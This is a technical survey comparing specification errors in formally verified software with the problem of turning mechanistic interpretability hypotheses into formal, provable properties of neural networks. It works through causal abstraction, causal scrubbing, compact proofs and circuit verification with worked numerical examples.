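| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 108,000 lines, over eight months of search | 16 | 2 | 11 in the shim layer, 3 in tools |
| HACL* | 245,000 lines of F*, nine years of use | No total | 2 | A larger number in 1,800 lines of stubs |
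| libcrux and hpke-rs | Two libraries, no line count | 13 | 2 | 9 in unverified code, 1 in a model of the processor, 1 in a proof |
| lean-zip | 105.8 million fuzzing runs | 2 | 0 | 1 in Lean's runtime, 1 in an unverified parser |

In the five rows with totals, property errors make up 8 of 46, or about one in six. Adding the written assumptions that proved false (three about processors and three about Chapar's network) gives 14 of 46, a little under a third. Unverified code accounts for most of the rest. These sums are only a rough guide, because the searches differed greatly and the CompCert row counts kinds of error instead of single bugs. The share of property errors ranges from none of lean-zip's two bugs to three of Intel's five.

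### Why the true share could be different

The samples are small, and some of the systems were research prototypes. Huang and colleagues point out that published accounts tend to describe successful projects. They also found it difficult to learn whether developers had verified later updates, so the record mostly covers systems as they were when the first proof was finished.

People also tend to find the kinds of bugs they look for. Fuzzing reveals crashes and wrong output, but a property error causes neither if the code is right. Neither of the specification bugs in the distributed systems made a server misbehave, and the errors in libcrux's specification did not change what the library computed. People found them by reading or by deliberately breaking the code. At Arm, a second specification exposed twelve errors that tests had missed. Few of the systems in the table have had that kind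 of check, so the table probably undercounts property errors.

Fonseca and colleagues' study of distributed systems has the opposite bias. They concentrated on the systems' source code and specifications and left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. A broader search could have found more bugs unrelated to the specification.

Most of these systems also had unusually clear requirements. A C compiler has a language standard to follow, ML-KEM has an official description with exact formulas, and zlib has an established file format. Their developers could still copy a formula wrongly, but they did not have to work out what users wanted.

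Projects that start from requirements in ordinary language seem to have more trouble. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, analysts compared the software that shuts down the reactor with its written requirements. They raised about 2,000 comments, and some 40% led to minor changes or checks of the specification, though none revealed a major problem. The team behind a driverless shuttle at a Paris airport worked hard to check its formal specification against the original text and found mistakes, but still could not be certain that the specification matched what people needed.

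These mistakes were found during verification, so they don't appear in counts of later problems. They suggest that property errors would be more common in a system with unsettled requirements. The survey offers no direct evidence about machine learning, because none of its 32 systems comes from that field.

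## How is a hypothesis about internals turned into a formal property?

The developers of libcrux could compare their rounding formula with NIST's standard, which defines the operation independently of their code. No such standard exists for the inside of a trained neural network, so researchers have to study the network itself to work out how it produces its outputs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main obstacle is complexity, since researchers can record every weight and activation.

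An interpretability hypothesis describes an object that already exists. The same is true of CompCert's descriptions of processor instructions, but processors have manuals and designers who can explain what they meant.

### The choices behind one sentence

Suppose a researcher says, "This part of the network compares a and b." Before anyone can prove or refute this, somebody has to settle at least five things:

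- The exact object: the weights, the units that make up "this part", and the arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, 0.501 rounds to 0.5, so a network that compares numbers perfectly on paper may treat these two as equal.
- The interpretation map, meaning which activations count as "a is larger". It could be any value above 0, or only values above 0.1.
- The domain. The claim might cover all numbers, numbers between 0 and 1, or only inputs like those in the training data. It might also cover internal states that no input produces.
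- How to measure error, and how much of it to tolerate.
- Whether the claim is about every input, the average over inputs, or the effect of interventions, such as replacing an activation with one from a different run.

### A network with three inputs

The following network takes three inputs between 0 and 1 and has two hidden units, one for each term:

f(a, b, c) = ReLU(a − b) + 5·ReLU(c − 0.9)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The hypothesis is "f computes ReLU(a − b)", which is the amount by which a exceeds b, or 0 if it doesn't. This leaves out f's other term, 5·ReLU(c − 0.9), so the hypothesis's error on any input equals that term. Suppose errors of up to 0.05 are acceptable.

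| Property | Error | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f matches ReLU(a − b) on every input with c at most 0.9 | 0 | Holds |
| f matches ReLU(a − b) on average, with c uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.025 | Holds |
| f matches ReLU(a − b) on every input | 0.5 when c = 1 | Fails |

The average is 0.025 because c exceeds 0.9 a tenth of the time, and when it does, the error averages 0.25. All three properties are fair readings of the English sentence.

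Other choices also change which claims hold. The square root of the average squared error, a common alternative, is 0.091, so the claim about the average fails. If c always lies between 0.9 and 1 where people use the network, the average error rises to 0.25. But if "this part" means the first hidden unit instead of the whole network, the hypothesis is exactly true for every input, because that unit computes exactly ReLU(a − b).

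The interpretation map can also cause a mistake. When a = 0.2, b = 0.7 and c = 1, the output is 0.5. Anyone who reads an output above 0 as "a is larger" will get this case wrong.

The right property depends on what the claim will be used for. An average may be enough to estimate typical performance. Someone worried that a rare input could change the network's behaviour needs the claim about every input, because a high value of c might be that rare input.

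### Causal abstraction

Different calculations can give the same answers, so even a perfect match between outputs would not show how a network works. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a faithful interpretation in terms of interventions. The details below come from the journal version, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025).

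The network and the proposed algorithm are both treated as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from the others. The network's model has a variable for every neuron, while the algorithm's has only a few. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and sets its value directly.

The researcher then chooses an alignment, which has two parts. One assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm and ignores any neurons left over. The other is an interpretation map for each group, which translates its activations into a value of the variable. Together these give a function τ that translates whole states of the network, and a function ω that translates interventions. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

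τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

where L is the network and H is the algorithm. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute.

One example in the article is a network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs true when both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does, and an output that compares them. Geiger and colleagues set the network's weights by hand so that four neurons correspond to each intermediate variable.

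The hypothesis is tested with interchange interventions, which run the network on a base input but replace some activations with those from a run on a source input. Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only one pair matches, so the output is false. The source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Copying the source's activations for the second pair should make the network act as if both pairs matched, and the output changes to true. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 81³ = 531,441 with two sources. A computer can check them all, and this network passes.

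Another example in the article is a network that compares two positive numbers and outputs the larger:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/2

The proposed algorithm tests whether x₁ ≥ x₂ and outputs x₁ if so and x₂ if not. As printed, the interpretation map assigns the answer "yes" whenever y₁ ≥ 0. But y₁ is the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so the answer is always "yes", even when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and assigning "yes" when y₂ = 0 instead would fix the mistake.

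After that repair, the algorithm matches the network on every ordinary input, but it still fails under interventions. If we run the network on 3 and 4 but copy in y₁ and y₂ from a run on 2 and 5, it outputs (0 + 3 + 7)/2 = 5. The algorithm still outputs 4, because the answer to "is x₁ ≥ x₂?" is "no" in both runs. The network's hidden units encode the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂ as well as its direction, and the algorithm has no variable for the size. The algorithm is therefore not a causal abstraction of this network by the article's own definition.

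Few trained networks will match a simple algorithm exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. It requires a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average or the worst case. For the network with inputs a, b and c, the error is 0.025 or 0.5 depending on these choices. Researchers often use interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice open on purpose. For safety, people might need a perfectly faithful interpretation on some inputs and accept a rougher one on others.

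The definition also doesn't help anyone find the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss a causal structure that is there. A method called distributed alignment search can learn part of the alignment by finding a rotation of the activations that makes a given algorithm fit. It worked on a network that was trained to do the task with the four shapes and whose weights show no sign of the algorithm, but the researchers still had to supply the algorithm.

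### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns a hypothesis into a test that a program can run. The hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a smaller diagram of the proposed computation, and a list of which nodes in the two diagrams correspond. It does not include a map from activations to concepts.

The test swaps activations between runs of the network on different inputs. Suppose that, according to the hypothesis, one part of the network checks whether the first input number is greater than 3. The answer is the same for 5 and 8, so copying that part's activation from one run to the other should make no difference. Parts that do not appear in the hypothesis can take their activations from any input in the dataset. The test works back from the output, making all the swaps the hypothesis allows, and then compares the network's average performance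 with and without them.

Many researchers test whether part of a network matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research argues that this can push the network into states it never normally enters, and that using activations from other real inputs is a fairer test. For example, the second hidden unit of the network f depends on c and does not appear in the hypothesis. Setting that unit to zero makes f equal ReLU(a − b) on every input, so the hypothesis would look perfect no matter how large the unit's normal effect was.

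Random swaps can miss a difference here as well. Suppose the network is meant to output ReLU(a − b), and c is independent of a and b. The average error is 0.025 both before and after the swaps, so the hypothesis again gets a perfect score. The swaps change which inputs have the error but not its average size. Comparing each output with the network's original output on the same input shows an average difference of about 0.047, which is just within the tolerance.

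Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The score is 100% if the swaps leave performance unchanged, and 0% if they make it as bad as with randomly shuffled labels. A hypothesis about which three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) matter and how two of them work scored 88%. A version with details of only the third head scored 84%, and one with details of all three scored 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more chances to be wrong.

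The team also studied induction, in which a model predicts the word B after A if A B appeared earlier in the text. Their first hypothesis about a two-layer model scored 35%. They then allowed the responsible heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and let information flow along some extra paths. The revised hypothesis scored 86%. Both scores are for web text the team selected because induction was likely to help there.

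It is hard to say whether 86% is good. The test allows swaps only between inputs with exactly equal values, yet the team was willing to accept hypotheses that passed imperfectly, and they describe this as an inconsistency. One member later wrote that the project's main contribution was negative, because it showed that explanations people had believed were not very faithful. The group gave up interpretability research a few months later, partly for this reason.

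### Four axioms and a logic puzzle

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, start from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by replacing exact values with simpler descriptions, such as "positive" for 7. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. At each step, an interpretation map α turns activations into concepts, and a second map γ turns concepts back into activations. They then require four things to be equal:

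| Axiom | What must be equal at step i |
| --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | The concepts in the network after i steps, and the algorithm's concepts after i steps |
| Component equivalence | The concepts in the network after step i, and the result of applying the algorithm's step i to the concepts in the network just before it |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output if the algorithm carries out the first i steps |
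| Component replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output if the algorithm carries out only step i |

Each equality must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a chosen distribution. In symbols, prefix equivalence is

Pr[α(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(α(x))] ≥ 1 − ε

where Tᵢ is the first i steps of the network and Hᵢ is the first i steps of the algorithm. The axioms about prefixes are necessary because errors can add up. If each of 100 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, and each on a different 1%, the whole chain is wrong on every input.

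In practice, tests based on causal abstraction or causal scrubbing usually check only the network's output, whereas the two equivalence axioms also require comparing the intermediate results.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a logic puzzle. Each puzzle is a formula such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), and the network predicts whether some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was correct on 99.76% of test cases.

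The researchers studied the network and concluded that its first layer collects the two halves of each clause. The second layer then tests the 32 possible combinations of values. Each of this layer's 34 important neurons responds to formulas that certain combinations make true. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network answers that the formula has a solution.

They described each of these neurons in two ways, as a simple list of combinations that activate it and as a decision tree, which can also express combinations that make it less active.

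| Measure at the second layer's neurons | Simple lists | Decision trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε for prefix equivalence | 0.309 | 0.182 |
| ε for prefix replaceability | 0.0029 | 0.0128 |

The lists are worse at predicting which neurons are active, but using them in place of the network's own computation changes fewer final answers. Someone who checked only those answers would prefer the less accurate description of the neurons.

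These figures also depend on γ. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, but use 2 when they turn "active" back into a number. Without this boost, the replacement changes up to 13.5% of answers with the lists and up to 24.9% with the decision trees.

The definition of "equal" has an even larger effect. At the first layer, the network and the algorithm agreed on all 80,000 test formulas, provided that "x₀ or x₁" counted as the same clause as "x₁ or x₀". Palumbo and colleagues report an ε of 0.0000374 for this result, because if the true error rate were higher, the chance of perfect agreement on that many formulas would be less than 5%. When they required the order to match, ε rose to 0.849. Ignoring the order is reasonable, because order makes no difference to the logic and little to the network's second layer.

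The choice is less obvious for a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in 2023 that it does this with sines and cosines. These take continuous values, so an exact match is unrealistic, and researchers have to decide which values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on the later steps, and found a perfect match. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε was 1. They acknowledge that the first, more lenient rule makes the equivalence axioms less able to check what happens inside the network.

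All these error rates are estimates from samples of inputs, so they do not prove that an axiom holds for a given distribution or for every input.

### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, proved a property for every input in its domain, and they derived that domain from the network itself. Most earlier proofs about image classifiers cover small neighbourhoods, showing that the network gives the right label to a particular image and to every image that differs from it by no more than a small amount in any pixel.

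Geng and colleagues found that these neighbourhoods around the training images were too small to cover any of the test images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the training image closest to one handwritten 1 in the test data differed from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel. Changing the pixels of that training image by at most 0.2 was enough to make the network classify it as an 8. A neighbourhood large enough to include the test image would therefore also contain an image that the network misclassifies.

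Their alternative uses neural activation patterns. A pattern lists some neurons that must be on (positive) and others that must be off, and ignores the rest. To find the pattern for the digit 1, they run the network on all the training images with that label. Neurons that are on for at least a proportion δ of the images go on the "on" list, and neurons that are on for at most 1 − δ go on the "off" list. An automatic prover called Marabou then tries to prove that

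for every image x, if x follows the pattern, the network labels x as 1

This covers every possible image that follows the pattern, including images nobody has collected. The researcher's choice of δ has a large effect:

| δ | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern, out of 1,135 | Test images of other digits that follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
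| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Marabou found counterexamples to the property at δ = 1.00. At δ = 0.99, it proved the property for a pattern that 84% of the test images of the digit 1 follow. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it and the proof becomes easier. The 84% matters as much as the proof because the theorem would be vacuous if no image followed the pattern, like a property about how a circuit handles requests when the circuit never receives one.

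The theorem connects the pattern in the network's internal state to the network's own label, so the network would also have to label a meaningless image 1 if that image followed the pattern. The connection with handwriting comes from the test images, not the proof. Geng and colleagues are therefore generous in suggesting that the pattern serves, to some extent, as a definition of the digit 1 that a machine can check.

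### What the analyst still has to decide

| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal abstraction | States must match after every permitted intervention | The algorithm, the alignment and the permitted interventions. The approximate version also needs a similarity measure, a distribution, a statistic and a cutoff |
| Causal scrubbing | Swaps between inputs with exactly equal values, and an average over a dataset | Both diagrams, the correspondence, the dataset, the measure of performance and the passing score |
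| The four axioms | Concepts and outputs must be equal at every step with probability 1 − ε | The algorithm, the steps, both maps, the meaning of "equal", the distribution and an acceptable ε |
| Activation patterns | Each neuron counts only as on or off, and the claim covers every input that follows the pattern | The label, the training images and δ |

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) says that researchers often leave such decisions unstated. Lin and Liu searched ten interpretability papers for the assumptions that would justify causal claims, such as that a replacement network's features are the ones the model uses. None of the papers had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such as faithfulness, without clearly separating it from the assumptions behind the causal claim.

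Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand. They also report finding no such section in a follow-up audit of 30 papers, but the audit's two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it provides little evidence about the main texts. Their remedy would take little work. They propose that papers state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption were false.

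Even if the choices were written down, testing a hypothesis about internals would still differ from ordinary verification. When a proof about software fails, either the code or the specification could be wrong, and developers can check each against what they wanted. When Redwood Research's first hypothesis about induction scored 35%, the team changed the hypothesis, which was sensible because they were trying to describe the model, not correct it. But a hypothesis revised until it fits one dataset may not fit another, and the team had no separate standard to compare it with.

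A conventional solver can check the 2-SAT network's answers by determining whether each formula has a solution, but there is no outside standard for the network's method. If the network solved every formula by a different method from the one Palumbo and colleagues describe, its answers would be just as correct, but their description would be wrong.

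## What has been proved about the internals of networks?

The simplest way to prove that a network has a property on every input is to test every input. Geiger and colleagues could do this because they had only 81. Testing them all soon becomes impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Researchers therefore look for proofs that cover many inputs at once.

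### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. The networks average 99.92% accuracy over the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the largest number is 12 and the other three are 10, the 12 gets about 80% of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the prediction. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

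Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that computes a number from the weights of a network M. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network of this design,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

Running C on a particular network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

The longest program checks every input, and the shorter ones rely on the explanation. Attention takes weighted averages, so the network's answers to simple inputs limit what it can do on more varied ones. For example, the network is right on the input 5, 9, 20, 3 if it is right on every sequence that ends in 3, has 20 as its largest number, and otherwise uses only numbers from the input, but not both 5 and 9. One such sequence is 5, 5, 20, 3. A shorter program therefore only has to check sequences with at most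 three different numbers. Even shorter programs check only pairs of numbers and assume the worst case for whatever they skip.

| What the program checks | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, adding worst cases carefully | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, adding worst cases simply | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

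The last two rows differ by one step. Suppose a score is f + g, where both terms depend on y. When y = 0, f is 0 and g is 10, and when y = 1, f is 10 and g is 0. The score is always 10, but adding the smallest f to the smallest g gives 0, because the two minimums occur at different values of y. The careful program moves the part of g that depends on y into f before taking the minimums. The explanation of the network helps because it shows which terms vary with which numbers.

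The gap between worst-case and typical error grows with the number of steps. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates the product well. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined as badly as possible, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

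The theorem concerns only the network's weights and the correct answers, not the explanation, so if the explanation is wrong, the proved accuracy will be low but not false. A mistake in Lau and colleagues' leakage contract was similarly harmless to their final theorem. The property Gross and colleagues proved was also easy to write down, because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is the largest. They say the method applies to any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". They used average accuracy, which gives little protection against a rare failure.

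### Explanations that were incomplete

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used the method to compare explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had published two explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that accounts for the observations behind both.

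Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the correct answer's lead in the idealised network and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right on that input. The program does not assume that the explanation is correct, so the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong.

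With the new explanation, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It proved nothing for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their explanation. The average lower bound on accuracy for the other 55 was 91.7%. One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network.

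A bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the program written from the explanation may assume worse cases than it needs to. Wu and colleagues call the step from explanation to program "itself informal, by necessity". A high bound from a fast program is much better evidence for an explanation than a 0% bound is against it, and it also seems to be better evidence than some intervention tests. Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier group's interventions on a network they knew did not fit that group's explanation, and the results still pointed in the same direction as the earlier ones.

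Neither of these studies used a transformer with an MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one with an MLP of 512 neurons, trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 59. The network represents numbers as angles, and each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle. Together, the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

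Here φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer, and k is one of four frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

Yip and colleagues proved a theorem about an internal part of the network without running the network on every input. The theorem limits the difference between the rectangles and the true area. The bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency. A bound of 1 would have allowed the rectangles to contribute nothing. The actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05.

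The formula they bounded also includes only each neuron's main frequency, so the theorem does not cover the contribution of a smaller, secondary frequency. Yip and colleagues found that this secondary frequency helps the network on inputs where the main one barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

People wrote all of these proofs by hand, each for a particular kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key obstacle to extending them to larger models. It outlines how one could in principle construct a compact proof from a crosscoder, a replacement network that finds features shared by several layers. Part of the error in such a proof comes from MLP neurons that respond to more than one feature.

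### Three guarantees for a circuit

A circuit can match a network on the inputs researchers test but fail on slightly different ones. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search image networks for circuits that come with up to three guarantees.

The first is agreement over a continuous region of inputs. If G is the network and C is the circuit, with everything outside the circuit fixed at chosen values, then

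|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ

for every image z whose pixels each differ by at most ε from those of one of a few given images.

The second guarantee is robustness to patching, the replacement of activations outside the circuit. The circuit must stay within δ of the network on the given images for every set of replacement activations that some image in the region could produce. Causal scrubbing makes similar replacements, but only with activations from a finite dataset.

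The third guarantee is minimality, and Hadad and colleagues define four versions of it. They illustrate these with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six parts with ⊕, and most of them cancel, so its output is always x₂.

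| Version | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer parts works | v₁ |

The last two circuits both match the network perfectly and have no unnecessary parts, but one copies x₂ and the other recovers it from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this whole line of work certifies a circuit's behaviour but does not identify a uniquely correct circuit.

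### Asking a verifier about two networks

A neural network verifier normally takes a single network, a region of inputs and a forbidden condition on the output, and tries to prove that no input in the region leads to that condition. To compare a network with a circuit, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input and treat the pair as one larger network. The forbidden condition is that the two outputs differ by more than δ.

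For patching, the full network processes an image from the region, and the copy processes one of the given images. The full network's activations outside the circuit replace the corresponding ones in the copy.

The search begins with the whole network and goes through its parts, starting near the output. It removes a part only if the verifier proves that what remains still has the required property. This produces a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit can never break it. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding parts is safe in this sense when the circuit must have both kinds of robustness and two conditions hold. The patching region must include the input region, and the network must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different images in the patching region. The second condition is demanding. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations,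 the network cannot produce a mixture in which they differ.

### Results on image networks

Hadad and colleagues compared their search with a standard one that checks agreement only on the given images, usually three at a time. The table shows the results for the first guarantee. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across an image.

| Images | Parts in network | Average size, standard circuit | Average size, proved circuit | Standard circuits that hold across the region | Average time for proved search |
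| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The search method guarantees that all the proved circuits hold across the region. The useful finding is that they are only 2% to 26% larger than the standard ones. The standard search takes less than a second but uses no altered images. Adding some random alterations to it might have brought its results closer to the proved ones with little extra computation.

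The regions are small. For digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01, far less than the 0.53 that separated Geng and colleagues' test image from its nearest training image. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, almost the whole network. The proved circuits for patching on CIFAR-10 also included most of the network, about 66 of the 72 filters.

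The choice of property also matters a great deal. The main experiments on classification require only that the circuit's score for the correct class stay within δ of the network's, and δ was 2 for digits. A circuit can meet this requirement and still choose a different class. Hadad and colleagues tried two alternatives on the digits:

| Property | Standard circuits that have it across the region |
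| --- | --- |
| Every class's score stays within 4 | 6% |
| The correct class's score stays within 2 | 19.2% |
| The correct class stays ahead of the runner-up by at least half its original lead | 73% |

A reader who saw only one of these rows could conclude that standard circuits nearly always fail or that most are sound, depending on the row.

### Paraphrases and replacement networks

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the features in replacement networks (sparse autoencoders and transcoders) stay the same when the wording of a sentence changes but its meaning does not. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the change. Their measure of overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If the lists share s features, the overlap is

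J = s / (40 − s)

They used three levels of paraphrase. The smallest replaces one word with a synonym, the middle one replaces all the content words before a target word, and the largest has a language model rephrase the sentence. The table gives the overlap in the worst layer for the smallest and largest levels.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
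| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.12 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, an overlap of 0.27 means the lists share eight or nine features, and 0.05 means they share about two. The other replacement networks did better, but all lost many features.

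To get these figures, Ladner and Althoff ran the model on paraphrases of each sentence and recorded its internal state at the target word. They then drew a box around the recorded states, from the lowest to the highest value in each coordinate, and used a program to search the box for the point with the smallest overlap. GPT-2's states have 768 coordinates, and a point in the box can take each one from a different paraphrase, so there may be no sentence that produces it. The overlap between real paraphrases could be much higher.

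The same limitation applies to the paper's opening example, the word "culture" in a request about growing a sample with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features had labels related to biology. A search inside the box found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight. Paraphrases were used only to set the size of the box, but the paper presents the result as the effect of a minor change such as replacing "someone" with "somebody".

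A change in features can also be correct, because a faithful replacement network should change when the model's computation does. GPT-2 itself predicts a different next token after 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases.

### What δ-equivalence guarantees

Ladner and Althoff therefore also compare each replacement network directly with the part of the model it imitates. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of internal states if, for every state h in H,

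every coordinate of SAE(h) is within δ of the same coordinate of h

where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. For a transcoder, the comparison is between its output and the output of the MLP layer.

The verifier, CORA, starts with the box of internal states and computes a shape guaranteed to contain every possible difference between the two. If the shape fits between −δ and δ in every coordinate, the property holds. The shape is usually larger than necessary, so the true worst difference may be smaller than the certified one. A search for bad points gives a lower limit on the true worst difference.

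For GPT-2's layer 1 autoencoder, the certified δ was typically below 1. Both limits rose in later layers, so a loose proof does not fully explain the poor results there. Ladner and Althoff judge the later layers too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the verifier's shape, which reduced the typical certified δ by about 90%, to roughly 50. The guarantee is still weak, because an error of 50 is far larger than the boxes, which typically extended only 0.69 from their centres in the widest coordinate. Ladner and Althoff also report that the volume of possible errors shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, but this is the same improvement multiplied across 768 dimensions.

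The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20 by computing the lowest and highest values each feature can take in the box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. After retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test. The paper's abstract describes the retrained networks as restoring an interpretation "that safety auditors can act on", which is hard to reconcile with losing the guarantee for 17 or 18 features.

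Each certificate covers one layer, one target word and one sentence. Its domain is the box around the internal states that Ladner and Althoff observed. They did not start with a set of possible sentences and prove which internal states those sentences could produce. If a new paraphrase leads to a state outside the box, the certificate does not apply. The certificate also does not cover the labels on the features, because δ-equivalence only compares numbers.

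Ladner and Althoff used Lean to check the extra steps in their soundness argument. Anyone relying on the results still has to trust CORA and the software it runs on, MATLAB.

### Why the proofs have not reached whole language models

| Work | Largest network or part | Domain of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross and colleagues | 8,320 weights | All sequences of four numbers |
| Hadad and colleagues | About 273,000 weights | Small regions around a few images |
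| Ladner and Althoff | An autoencoder with about 537 million weights | A box around the observed states in one layer |

The autoencoder in the last row, which is for Llama 3.2 1B, is far larger than the other two networks, yet the median check in Ladner and Althoff's experiments took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The number of weights is therefore not the main obstacle to this kind of proof. An autoencoder has only one nonlinear step, whereas a language model has dozens of layers, each of which adds to the verifier's overestimate.

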